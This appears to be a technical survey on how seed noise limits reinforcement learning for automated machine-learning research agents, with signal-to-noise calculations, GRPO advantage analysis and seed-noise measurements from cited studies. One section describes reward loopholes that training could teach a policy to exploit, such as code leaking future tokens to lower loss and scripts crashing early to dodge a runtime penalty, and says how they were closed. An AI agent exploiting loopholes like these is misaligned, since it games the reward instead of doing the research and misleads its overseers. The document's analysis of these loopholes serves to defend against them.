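# Signal-to-noise limits on reinforcement learning from noisy research-outcome rewards

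## Research choices as actions and experiment scores as rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that rates the result. Training then makes highly rewarded actions more likely. In a board game, the reward records a win or a loss. For a language model practising mathematics, it usually records whether the final answer is correct. The same method can train an agent to do machine-learning research, where the action is a decision about an experiment and the reward is the experiment's score.

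Unlike a checked mathematical answer, an experiment's score varies between runs, even with the same code and data, because training a neural network involves random draws. If a change to the experiment has only a small effect, this variation can hide it, and an agent that learns from single scores will often learn from chance differences. How often this happens depends mainly on the ratio of the size of the effect to the random spread in scores.

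### From a proposal to a reward

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a complete loop of this kind around Qwen3-30B, an open-weight language model. One of their two tasks starts from nanoGPT, a small public codebase for training language models. The agent must find a change that lowers the validation loss of a 124-million-parameter model after 25 minutes of training. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text it did not train on.

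The prompt contains the existing code and a request for ideas. Qwen3-30B reasons and then states one idea in ordinary language. A second language model turns the idea into a code change. It drafts ten versions in parallel, gets up to two chances to repair a version that does not fit the codebase, and submits the first one that does. A scheduler finds free processors for the experiment, which returns a loss. The reward is one divided by that loss, or zero if the code fails. Training then updates only the model that proposes ideas.

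Si and colleagues collected 128 ideas for each update on this task and ran each idea on eight GPUs. If every run uses its full 25 minutes, one update takes about 430 GPU-hours.

Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, used a smaller, four-billion-parameter model that writes whole scripts for data-science competition tasks. The script is the action, and the reward comes from its measured performance.

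A *research choice* is whatever the agent decides before an experiment runs, such as a change of optimizer, architecture or data. The *policy* is the agent's probability distribution over research choices. For a language model, the network's parameters determine the policy, and training changes the policy by updating those parameters.

### The score as an average plus noise

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. In a typical training run, it determines the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples. *Seed noise*, written σ, is the standard deviation of the score across reruns of the same experiment with different seeds.

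The *true effect* of a research choice is the change it causes in the average score over all seeds. Nobody observes this directly, because every run uses a particular seed. The *gap* Δ is the difference in true effect between two choices. The *signal-to-noise ratio* d = Δ/σ is the gap divided by the seed noise σ.

A simple model of the reward puts these together:

r = μ(choice) + σ·ε

Here μ(choice) is the average score of that choice over all seeds, and ε is a fresh random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) analyses learning under the same model, except that σ may differ between choices. The normal distribution is a convenient assumption, but it poorly describes the terrible scores that some real training runs give when they diverge.

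In a hypothetical example, two research choices have true validation losses that differ by 0.002, and the seed noise is 0.01, so d = 0.002/0.01 = 0.2.

Suppose a researcher runs each choice once and keeps the one with the lower loss. The difference between the two scores has an average of 0.002 in favour of the better choice. Its standard deviation is √2 × 0.01, or about 0.014, because both runs contribute noise. The average therefore lies only 0.14 standard deviations above zero, and the chance of a correct ranking is

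Φ(d/√2) = Φ(0.14) ≈ 56%,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. The worse choice wins the other 44% of the time, so a single comparison is slightly better than a coin toss. At d = 1 the same formula gives 76%, and at d = 3 it gives 98%.

The unit of the score hardly matters. Si and colleagues use one divided by the loss, which near a loss of 3.28 shrinks a difference of 0.002 to about 0.00019. It shrinks the noise by the same factor, so d stays at 0.2. Which two choices one compares matters much more. Working code scores about 0.30 on that scale and broken code scores zero, so with the illustrative noise the signal-to-noise ratio is above 300. An agent can learn from very few examples to write code that runs, even in an environment where it can barely tell two working ideas apart.

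### Random noise and systematic error

The term σ·ε covers only errors that are unrelated to the choice. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty automatic graders, distinguishes random from systematic grading errors for answers that are either right or wrong. An error is random if, given whether the answer is correct, it is independent of the question and the response. It is systematic if a feature of the response triggers it, such as a certain layout or word. Training can teach a policy to produce that feature and collect the undeserved reward, but it can't teach a policy to exploit random errors.

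Averaging experiment scores over repeated runs reduces seed noise but not systematic error. Averaging n runs divides the standard deviation of the seed noise by √n, so with σ = 0.01 per run, the mean of 100 runs has a standard deviation of 0.001. If a bug lowers the reported loss of one choice by 0.005, that error stays at 0.005 however many runs are averaged.

Si and colleagues met such a bug repeatedly during early development. Some proposed changes to the attention mechanism gave the small model access to the future tokens it was supposed to predict. This lowered the loss without improving training, and would have done so on every seed. The researchers froze the evaluation settings and added a procedure that predicts one token at a time. Tian and Yang closed a different loophole. Their method subtracts a penalty for running time, so a failing script could avoid nearly all of that penalty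 by crashing on its first line. They now penalize every failure as if it had run for the full time limit, and add a fixed penalty of 10.

Systematic errors can also arise without a bug. In Si and colleagues' second task, where the agent tries to improve a reinforcement learning algorithm, the reward is the highest validation accuracy reached during the run. A choice that makes accuracy fluctuate more can raise that maximum without raising the typical accuracy. Si and colleagues also warn that the best ideas in small experiments may not carry over to larger models or other datasets, and running more seeds at the small scale would not reveal this.

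In controlled experiments on automatically graded tasks, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that systematic errors can slow training, stall it at a plateau or make it collapse, depending on the type of error. Running more seeds reduces seed noise but does not correct systematic errors. A policy trained on a biased score can become very good at exploiting the bias, and low seed noise would only help it learn to do so faster.

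### The policy-gradient update

Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of sampled choices in proportion to how far their reward exceeds a reference score, the *baseline*. If the reward falls below the baseline, the probability goes down. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the rule its classic form:

change in θ = η · (r − b) · ∇ log π(choice)

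The symbol θ stands for the policy's parameters, η for the learning rate (step size), b for the baseline, and π(choice) for the policy's probability of the sampled choice. The gradient ∇ log π(choice) is the direction in parameter space that makes this choice more likely. The difference r − b is the *advantage*, which sets the sign and size of the update.

This rule works even though the agent sees only one noisy score and knows none of the averages. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives it for language models. In the one-choice case, the expected reward is the sum of π(a)·μ(a) over all choices a. Its gradient is the sum of μ(a)·∇π(a), which the agent cannot compute directly because it doesn't know μ(a). But ∇π(a) equals π(a)·∇ log π(a), so the gradient is also the average of μ(a)·∇ log π(a) over choices drawn from the policy.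 The score from a single draw, multiplied by ∇ log π(a), is an unbiased estimate of that average because the seed noise ε averages zero whatever the choice.

Williams proved in general that, with one learning rate η for all parameters, the average update equals η times the gradient of expected reward. Any single update can still point the wrong way.

The baseline b also has no effect on the average update, provided it does not depend on the sampled choice. The probabilities sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero, and multiplying them all by b still gives zero. Subtracting b can reduce the scatter of individual updates. Suppose all accuracies lie near 0.48. If b is zero, every sampled choice, good or bad, gets a large push upward, and the pushes cancel only over many samples, leaving the small real differences. Setting b to 0.48 means the update uses only each score's difference from 0.48.

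In the simplest policy, each choice has one adjustable number, its preference, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the preferences. If two choices start at 50% each, η = 1, and the first receives an advantage of 0.5, its preference rises by 0.25 and the other's falls by 0.25. The first choice's probability then rises to about 62%. The update is the same whether the 0.5 came from a better choice or from a lucky random seed.

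### GRPO and a group of four scores

A baseline has to come from somewhere. Older methods for language models train a second large network to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which does without that network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards with each other:

advantage of response i = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

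This calculation uses four invented runs. The reward is minus the validation loss, so a higher reward is better. The group's mean loss is 3.280 and its standard deviation is 0.006.

| Run | Validation loss | Reward minus group mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.270 | +0.010 | +1.67 |
| B | 3.286 | −0.006 | −1.00 |
| C | 3.282 | −0.002 | −0.33 |
| D | 3.282 | −0.002 | −0.33 |

The update makes the proposal behind run A more likely and the other three less likely, with the largest decrease for the proposal behind run B. The full method also limits how much the policy can change in one step.

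The group mean includes the score being judged, which breaks Williams's condition on the baseline, but the only effect is a constant factor. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that subtracting the group mean is equivalent to subtracting the mean of the other responses, up to a rescaling. For run A, the other three scores average 3.2833, a difference of 0.0133, which is exactly 4/3 of the 0.010 in the table. A slightly different learning rate compensates for this factor.

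Dividing by the standard deviation is the step that changes the objective. It removes information about how much the losses in the group differed. If the four losses had been ten times closer together, the advantages would have been the same. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that this division amplifies noise in the update for prompts whose rewards vary little.

### The bandit as a simplified model

Most of the theory on noisy rewards concerns the *bandit*, the simplest reinforcement learning problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks from a set of options, called *arms*, whose average rewards are unknown. After each pick, the agent sees one noisy reward and adjusts its policy. The usual measure of performance is *regret*, the total reward lost by not always picking the best arm. With the illustrative gap of 0.002, an agent that picks at random between the two choices for 1,000 runs picks the worse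 one about 500 times, for a regret of about 1.0 in units of loss.

The bandit isolates the effect of d on learning, but it omits long sequences of actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a research agent that investigates whether larger GRPO groups improve mathematical reasoning. Over about a dozen steps, the agent searches for earlier work, plans an experiment, runs it at several group sizes, plots the results and writes a report. If a reward came only at the end, training would have to divide the credit among all these decisions. Even a single proposal is a long sequence of actions, because a language model produces it token by token, and standard GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage.

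A bandit algorithm also keeps a separate record for each arm, whereas a language model stores everything in shared parameters. An update that favours one learning-rate schedule will probably favour similar schedules too, perhaps on other tasks. This could let the agent pool weak evidence from many experiments and so do better than bandit theory predicts, but it could equally spread the influence of one lucky run.

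These omissions matter more in some set-ups than in others. Si and colleagues trained on one fixed prompt per task, with one proposal and one score at a time, which is close to a bandit with a very large number of arms. The exact wording of an idea may never recur, so an arm is best treated as a family of similar proposals. In their first nanoGPT batch, 51 of the 128 ideas belonged to two families: swapping one normalization layer for another, and averaging the model's weights over the course of training. Tian and Yang's agent fits the bandit model less well, because each new prompt includes an earlier script with its score and running time, and a choice in one round changes the problem the agent faces in the next.

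## How large seed noise is beside the effect of a research choice

Estimates of the signal-to-noise ratio d tend to be rough, because researchers who repeat an experiment at all often stop at three seeds. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the seed noise σ after three runs extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it. Many of the values of d below are therefore so uncertain that a factor of two between them means little.

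### Initial weights, data order and hardware

Concern about seed noise predates research agents. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) compared several sources of randomness and found that the random selection of training and test examples changed scores more than the initial weights did. In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained image classifiers with up to 10,000 seeds. Scores usually varied little between seeds, but seeds that did much better or worse than average were easy to find. Agarwal and colleagues (2021) argued that results from a few seeds should be reported with their uncertainty. Jain and Linares (2026) apply this point to automated research in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*.

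Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, tried to separate the sources of seed noise for a language model with 163 million parameters. Each run took about three hours and 24 minutes on eight A100 GPUs and cost more than $50. Three runs with entirely different seeds reached test losses of 3.692, 3.673 and 3.654, a standard deviation of 0.019. Changing only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.0085, and changing only the seed of the training loop gave 0.0061. The main random element in the training loop was dropout, which switches off a random 10% of the network's activations at each step.

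Thomas concluded that the initial weights cause most of the noise. However, the post's two smaller figures, 0.012 and 0.0087, are wrong because the calculation leaves out the division by the number of runs. With the corrected values, three runs per condition are far too few to tell the two sources apart.

Differences in initial weights alone can cause noise. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) reports five runs of a 5.5-million-parameter model that differed only in initial weights, and their validation losses had a standard deviation of 0.0033. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) also held the data order fixed, in 26 five-minute runs of a small language model on a Mac mini. The number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of text had a standard deviation of 0.038 across those runs. Neither experiment measured how much noise a different data order would add.

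In reinforcement learning, the training data depend on chance. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, divide the variation between runs into differences at initialization and differences in the data each agent sees. The agent's own actions generate those data, so a small early difference can change the data it learns from afterwards. This matters for a research agent whose experiments are reinforcement learning runs, as in the second task of Si and colleagues.

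Hardware added almost no noise to training in two direct checks. Thomas repeated the original run with the same seed on another rented machine, more than a month later, and got bit-for-bit identical weights. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained their baseline on two kinds of accelerator and got average benchmark accuracies within 0.0001 of each other, about a twentieth of the seed noise they measured.

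### Noise from the evaluation

A test set is a finite sample of questions, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. Papers often report only this sampling error. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, compared sampling error with the noise from training. They fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek and tested it on 1,000 questions, with a reported sampling error of ±3.4 percentage points. For several weeks they had blamed disappointing scores on the training data and had built five more datasets to raise the scores. They then retrained one configuration with three seeds, which set the data order and the initial values of the added weights. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points.

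Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the training variance as roughly twice the sampling error. The standard deviation across the three runs is 4.4 points. If the sampling error of ±3.4 points is a 95% interval, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.7, so the ratio is closer to 2.5. The 4.4 estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7, but even the lower end exceeds 1.7.

The two errors also affect a learning agent differently. If every experiment uses the same 1,000 questions, the sampling error is the same for every seed, so it acts as a systematic error in the comparison between two choices.

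The ratio is closer to one in *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), which scores generated text by its overlap with a reference text, using chrF++. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.62 to 0.97 points. The interval from resampling the test set was 1.7 to 2.0 points wide, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.4 to 0.5 points.

Evaluating an agent adds noise even when nobody retrains the model. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests. They tested three models with two scaffolds (the programs that let a model use tools) at two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. Across the ten runs of each combination, the standard deviation of the percentage solved was mostly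 between 1.0 and 1.8 points, and the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

At temperature zero, a model always picks its most probable next token, so in theory it should give the same answer every time. The noise persisted because floating-point rounding and request batching can still change a token. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. So hardware and software nondeterminism, which was negligible in the two training checks, is enough to produce ordinary-sized noise in long agent runs.

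*Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs faster, separates noise in the agent's search from noise in the measurement. Judging the same submissions a second time showed about 1.5 points of uncertainty, partly from timing and partly because ten submissions switched between correct and incorrect. Independent agent runs had a standard deviation of 2.5 to 4.4 points. About a third of the variance between runs seems to come from the judging and the rest from the search, but three runs are too few to tell which is larger.

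### The speedrun's noise and its acceptance rule

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The rules in its repository, *Modded-NanoGPT*, require enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that the mean loss is at most 3.28. Here p is the probability that runs with a true mean of exactly 3.28 would average at least this far below it, relative to their scatter.

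The number of runs a submission needs to pass depends on how far its average loss is below the target. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), an account of a record from May 2026, gives a seed noise of about 0.0014. At that level, a submission that averages 3.278 needs about six runs, and one that averages 3.279 needs about 14. The target is fixed and doesn't depend on the previous record. The contest ranks valid submissions by time.

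The rules waive the test for changes that only make the same computation run faster, and records 22 to 25 used this exemption. The holder of record 24 later tested them and found that records 23 and 24, and most likely the other two, had a mean loss of about 3.281. Keller Jordan, who maintains the contest, thinks the cause was a separate change to some number-format constants, made while retiming record 21. The error of 0.001 was smaller than the seed noise, so a single run could not have revealed it.

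The May 2026 record shows how large a successful change is on this scale. Its authors tried a couple of dozen ideas, first with one run each to remove clear failures and then with about eight. The winning change removes from the output of an attention layer the part that repeats the current token's own information, and lets each attention head learn how much to remove. They measured three versions ten times each:

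| Version | Training steps | Mean loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous record | 1,440 | 3.27941 | 0.00145 |
| Previous record, shortened | 1,410 | 3.28316 | 0.00093 |
| New attention change | 1,410 | 3.27865 | 0.00105 |

The change lowers the loss by 0.0045 at 1,410 steps, about three times the seed noise. But the new record also uses a shorter schedule, which gives up most of that gain. Its loss is only 0.0008 lower than that of the previous record at its full length, a d of about 0.5, and ten runs of each do not establish a difference. The new record saves 0.55 seconds, about three times the spread in running times. An agent rewarded on final loss would therefore find this improvement much harder to detect than one rewarded on the time needed to reach a target loss.

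Requiring repeats also makes it harder to select lucky seeds. *Who Moved the Frontier?* cites a study that ran unchanged code 693 times on a benchmark modelled on the speedrun. The study estimated that a check with one seed and a minimum gain of 64 training steps would count about one useless change in seven as an improvement. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes coding agents on another track of the contest, which allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings and counts steps instead of seconds. The agents made about 10,000 runs and lowered the record from 2,990 to 2,930 steps, a gain of 2%. They used 31 runs to support one intermediate candidate at 2,950 steps.

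OpenAI's Parameter Golf, a contest for small language models, also sets a minimum effect size. Its rules, under *record submissions*, require an improvement of at least 0.005 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of the loss) over the current best, shown at p < 0.01. Smaller real improvements therefore don't count, however many runs support them. If the seed noise there resembled the speedrun's, a change of 0.005 would have a d of about 3.5. The organizers also reproduced every submission on the record leaderboard, according to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*.

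Noise levels from one codebase do not apply to another. The speedrun's seed noise is about 0.04% of its loss, while Thomas's is about 0.5%, although the two models are similar in size. Very long training runs can be as repeatable as the speedrun. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), a comparison of ways to train with 4-bit numbers, repeated one method three times for each of two models. After a trillion tokens, the largest difference between repeats was 0.03% to 0.06% of the loss.

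### Values of d

Thomas mainly wanted to find out which of eight training changes had helped. The original table compared each change with a baseline loss of 3.692, which later turned out to be the worst of the three fully reseeded runs. Gradient clipping (a cap on the size of each update) appeared to lower the loss by 0.014, but its loss is 0.005 higher than the three-run mean of 3.673. The improvement from adding biases to the attention layers shrinks from 0.023 to 0.004 when measured against the mean. Only the new learning-rate schedule keeps a large advantage, of 0.071.

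The original comparison is partly justified. Some of the changes left the initial weights untouched, and runs that start from the same weights share some of their seed noise, so Thomas thinks most of the gains from those changes were real. But the baseline was also the worst of the three runs that shared its initial weights, so this argument supports only part of the apparent improvement.

Zhao and colleagues measured d more systematically. They trained a baseline 1.2-billion-parameter Transformer and 19 published modifications of it with the same data and recipe. The score was the average accuracy on 12 benchmarks, and three baseline runs gave a seed noise (σ) of 0.0021. Six modifications scored more than 2σ above the baseline, six scored more than 2σ below it, and seven fell in between. After a correction for testing 19 changes at once, only two improvements remained significant.

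Most of these modifications were run only once, so chance shifts each estimated d by about ±1. For QK-Norm, the first run gave a d of 2.5, while the average of three runs implies about 3.1.

The good modifications also differ much less from each other than from the baseline. QK-Norm and another modification, Sandwich Norm, each beat the baseline by about 2.5σ, but their scores differ by only 0.0002, or 0.1σ. An agent could soon learn to prefer either one to the baseline and still have almost no evidence about which of the two is better.

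Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, had the same difficulty comparing rewards for reinforcement learning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to decide whether an assistant should join a conversation or stay silent. Rewarding only correct decisions gave a score of 0.520, and adding a bonus for reasoning that influences the decision gave 0.549. The untrained model scored between the two, at 0.536. When Mendi and Bent repeated an objective with other seeds, the scores varied enough that seed noise could account for all of these differences, so they do not rank the three models.

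The table below gives d for comparisons where both the gap and the seed noise were measured. The sign of each effect is ignored. Thomas's gaps use the mean of the three baseline runs.

| Source | Comparison | Gap Δ | Seed noise σ | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Training examples selected for structure, or drawn at random | 0.5 points | 4.4 points | 0.1 |
| *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* | Llama-3.2-3B or Qwen2.5-3B | 0.09 chrF++ | 0.62–0.97 | 0.1 |
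| Thomas | Biases in the attention layers | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.2 |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Devstral-2 at temperature 0.2 or 0 | 0.3 points | 1.4 points | 0.2 |
| *modded nanoGPT WR* | New record or previous record, final loss | 0.0008 | 0.0014 | 0.5 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Largest effect in their power calculation | 6.3 points | 4.4 points | 1.4 |
| Thomas | Removing dropout | 0.032 | 0.019 | 1.7 |
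| *Who Moved the Frontier?* | Halving the batch size | about 0.11 | 0.038 | 3 |
| *modded nanoGPT WR* | Attention change at equal steps | 0.0045 | 0.0014 | 3 |
| Thomas | New learning-rate schedule | 0.071 | 0.019 | 4 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Softpick, a replacement for softmax in attention | 0.0090 | 0.0021 | 4 |
| *Who Moved the Frontier?* | Halving the depth setting | about 0.34 | 0.038 | 9 |
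| Bjarnason and colleagues | DeepSWE-preview at temperature 1 or 0 | 11 points | 1.0 point | 11 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Sigmoid attention (harmful) | 0.161 | 0.0021 | 78 |

The values span almost three orders of magnitude, so no value of d is typical of machine-learning research. Changes that somebody thought worth testing or publishing are also overrepresented in reports, so we can learn little from them about the distribution of d among changes an agent would propose.

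Some rows involve further assumptions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured the noise on one configuration and used that estimate for others. The noise may also differ between choices. Zhao and colleagues found noise of 0.0021 for the baseline and 0.0013 for Softpick, although three runs of each are weak evidence of a real difference.

### Crashes and collapsed runs

A single σ describes the noise poorly when a run either works normally or fails badly. Two of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three runs differ by 0.2 points, while the third is about 7.6 points lower. In that third run, the model failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 3% and 10% in the others, and its logic score fell from about 55 to 36.

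Suppose that one run in three loses 7.6 points by chance and that the other runs hardly vary. The standard deviation is then about 3.6 points. If one choice is truly better by 2 points, d is about 0.56, and the normal-distribution formula gives a 65% chance that a single comparison ranks the two correctly. The actual chance is 78%, because the ranking is wrong only if the better choice's run loses the 7.6 points and the other run doesn't. But when the ranking is wrong, the worse choice appears to win by 5.6 points, nearly three times the real difference.

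*When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) reports experiments on GEPA, a method that searches for better prompts. Some settings that seemed disastrous with one seed came within a few points of the baseline when rerun with two other seeds.

Rare crashes can add enough noise to hide a small difference. On the reward scale of Si and colleagues, Section 1's illustrative gap is 0.00019 and d is 0.2. If 1% of runs under each choice crashed by chance and earned zero instead of about 0.30, the standard deviation would rise to about 0.03 and d would fall to about 0.006.

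Repeated runs show whether a failure comes from chance or from the research choice itself. In the Nepali experiments, one fine-tuning run diverged while its replicates did not, which points to chance. HybridNorm was one of the two significant improvements in Zhao and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter experiments, but at 3 billion parameters it diverged on all three seeds, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500. This failure is part of the choice's true effect, and an agent should learn to avoid HybridNorm at that scale.

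### Smaller gaps as the baseline improves

Gaps tend to shrink as researchers tune a baseline. For a numerical setting h with its best value at h*, the loss near the optimum is approximately

L(h) ≈ L(h*) + (k/2)(h − h*)²,

where k measures how sharply the loss rises. Halving the distance to h* cuts the remaining improvement to a quarter. The seed noise has no reason to fall at the same rate, so d shrinks.

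The speedrun has reached this stage for many settings. In an experiment for the May 2026 record, the model could learn the sharpness of its attention, and training returned every value to about 1.0, its existing setting, within 200 steps. The record's write-up describes the code as a tight local optimum in nearly every direction tried. New optimizers and schedules were also tested untuned against components that others had tuned for months, so an idea that measured worse might have helped after tuning.

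The early records each saved minutes. The second cut the time from 45 minutes to 31.4, and the twelfth cut it from 7.2 to 5.03. Record 41 saved 0.8 seconds, and the May 2026 change saved about 0.6. But the decline was not steady. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell to two minutes and 20 seconds. A baseline whose existing settings are close to optimal may still gain from a new component, as happened with the attention change.

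When the baseline is untuned, a research choice can have an effect much larger than the seed noise. The Mac mini experiments used settings that suited the machine badly, and halving the depth setting, which also made the model narrower, gained about nine times the seed noise. Jain and Linares's agent tuned the training of spacecraft controllers, and on both problems the final controller beat the baseline by many standard deviations of seed noise. In the docking problem, the agent's controller stayed outside the forbidden zone on every seed, while a random search over the same settings found no controller that satisfied the safety constraint.

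A choice can also have a large effect on one measure and almost none on another. Before Kirouane and Petrocheilos's fine-tuning, none of 1,000 reasoning traces met their criterion for being in Greek. Afterwards about 98% did, and the three seeds showed no difference in reasoning language even though their accuracy differed by 7.7 points. One run would have given a clear signal if the reward were based on reasoning language, but reliably detecting a 6.3-point effect on accuracy would have taken about 11 seeds per choice.

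## What noise does to a single policy update

A policy with only two research choices gives probability p to the better one and 1 − p to the other. A number θ, the *logit*, sets both probabilities through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so raising θ makes the better choice more likely. An update based on N experiments should raise θ, but seed noise can make it lower θ instead. How often this happens depends on d, N and p.

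### The signal-to-noise ratio of an update

Under Williams's rule, each run contributes its advantage r − b multiplied by the gradient of the log-probability of its choice. With one logit, this gradient is 1 − p for the better choice and −p for the worse one. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average scores of the two choices, the average contribution of a run is

p(1 − p)(μ₁ − b) − (1 − p)p(μ₂ − b) = p(1 − p)Δ.

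Seed noise adds σε times the same factor, 1 − p or −p. The mean square of that factor is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p), so the noise from one run has a standard deviation of σ√(p(1 − p)). Averaging N independent runs divides this by √N. The signal-to-noise ratio of the whole update is therefore

p(1 − p)Δ / [σ√(p(1 − p)/N)] = d√(N·p(1 − p)),

and if the noise is roughly normal, the update points the right way with probability Φ(d√(N·p(1 − p))).

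This leaves out a small source of variance that would remain even without seed noise, which is that the policy samples the two choices in varying proportions. With the baseline at the policy's average reward, this extra variance is at most d² times the seed-noise variance, or 4% at d = 0.2, and it is zero at p = 0.5.

A bad baseline would matter far more. If the reward is minus a loss of about 3.28 and the baseline b is zero, every advantage is close to −3.28, and the noise in the update is about 328 times as large as with an accurate baseline and σ = 0.01. Restoring the signal-to-noise ratio would take roughly 100,000 times as many runs. GRPO's group mean avoids this problem because it differs from the true average by only about σ/√N.

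In the running example, Δ = 0.002 and σ = 0.01. At p = 0.5, the average update is 0.0005 before multiplying by the learning rate. With eight runs, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0018, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.28 and the update has a 61% chance of going in the right direction. With 128 runs, the number Si and colleagues collected per update, the noise falls to 0.00044, the ratio rises to 1.13 and the chance rises to 87%. So even at some 430 GPU-hours per update, about one update in eight would make the better choice less likely.

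The table gives the chance of the right direction at d = 0.2.

| Probability of the better choice | 8 runs | 32 runs | 128 runs | 512 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 61% | 71% | 87% | 99% |
| p = 0.1 | 57% | 63% | 75% | 91% |
| p = 0.01 | 52% | 54% | 59% | 67% |

Updates quickly become more reliable as the effect grows. At d = 1 and p = 0.5, an update from eight runs points the right way 92% of the time, and at d = 3 an update almost never points the wrong way.

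The bottom row of the table is probably the most relevant to a new idea, which tends to start with a low probability. At p = 0.01, a batch of 128 runs contains on average 1.3 runs of the better choice. The ratio is 0.23, about what five runs would give at p = 0.5. The other 126 or so runs measure the average score of the common choice precisely, but this barely improves the comparison because there are only one or two runs of the better choice.

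The normal approximation also does not account for the roughly 28% of batches (0.99¹²⁸) that contain no run of the rare choice. With the group mean as the baseline, such a batch leaves θ unchanged, because the advantages sum to zero and are all multiplied by the same factor. If we weight each possible number of rare runs by its probability, the update is in the right direction for 43% of batches, in the wrong direction for 29%, and zero for 28%.

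### The gradient noise scale

McCandlish and colleagues described the same trade-off for neural networks in general in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018). Their *gradient noise scale* is the variance of the gradient from one sample, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For the two-choice policy this is

σ²p(1 − p) / [p(1 − p)Δ]² = 1 / [d²p(1 − p)].

At p = 0.5 the noise scale equals 4σ²/Δ², or 100 runs in the running example, and at p = 0.01 it is about 2,500 runs. The signal-to-noise ratio of an update is √(N / noise scale), where N is the number of runs in the batch. At p = 0.5, a batch of 100 runs therefore has a ratio of 1 and points the right way 84% of the time. Noise dominates the update when the batch is much smaller than the noise scale, but once the batch is much larger, extra runs mostly refine a direction that is already right.

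OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018) reports that, across a wide range of tasks, the noise scale predicts how far training can be spread over parallel machines, and that more complex tasks tend to have noisier gradients. For a research agent, the noise scale roughly indicates how many experiments are worth running in parallel before the next update.

The noise scale gives only a rough idea of the best batch size, though. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, argues that using gradient noise to choose a batch size requires strong assumptions, and uses a direct empirical method instead. In language-model pretraining, the largest useful batch grew as training went on. Starting with small batches and enlarging them brought a one-billion-parameter model to a slightly better loss in 43% fewer steps. The noise scale of the two-choice policy also grows as the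 policy comes to favour one choice, from 100 runs at p = 0.5 to about 2,500 at p = 0.99. That growth comes from the shrinking factor p(1 − p), and the growth in pretraining may have a different cause.

Small, noisy updates can use runs about as efficiently as large ones. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) trained language models with GRPO at different batch sizes, adjusting the learning rate for each. Over the range measured, progress depended approximately on the total number of samples, not on how many updates they were divided into, except in runs with 2,048 and 4,096 prompts per batch. Below a limit of that kind, sixteen updates from eight experiments each, with a suitably adjusted learning rate, can make about as much progress as one update from 128.

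A language model has billions of parameters instead of one logit, so an update can be off by any angle. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, approximate the expected cosine of the angle between an update and the true gradient as

c / √(1 + ν/B),

where ν is the noise scale, B is the batch size, and c is the cosine for an infinitely large batch. An unbiased method has c = 1. With ν = 100, a batch of eight then gives a cosine of 0.27 and a batch of 128 gives 0.75. If the method is biased, c is below 1 and no batch size can push the expected cosine past it. A bug that systematically inflates some scores would impose the same kind of ceiling.

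### Full-sized advantages from pure noise

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the advantages in every group have a standard deviation of 1, whatever caused the rewards to vary. In the running example at p = 0.5, the difference between the two choices contributes a variance of Δ²/4 = 0.000001 and seed noise contributes 0.0001, so about 99% of the variance in the advantages is noise. If all the proposals in a group are equally good, all of the variance is noise, but the advantages are just as large.

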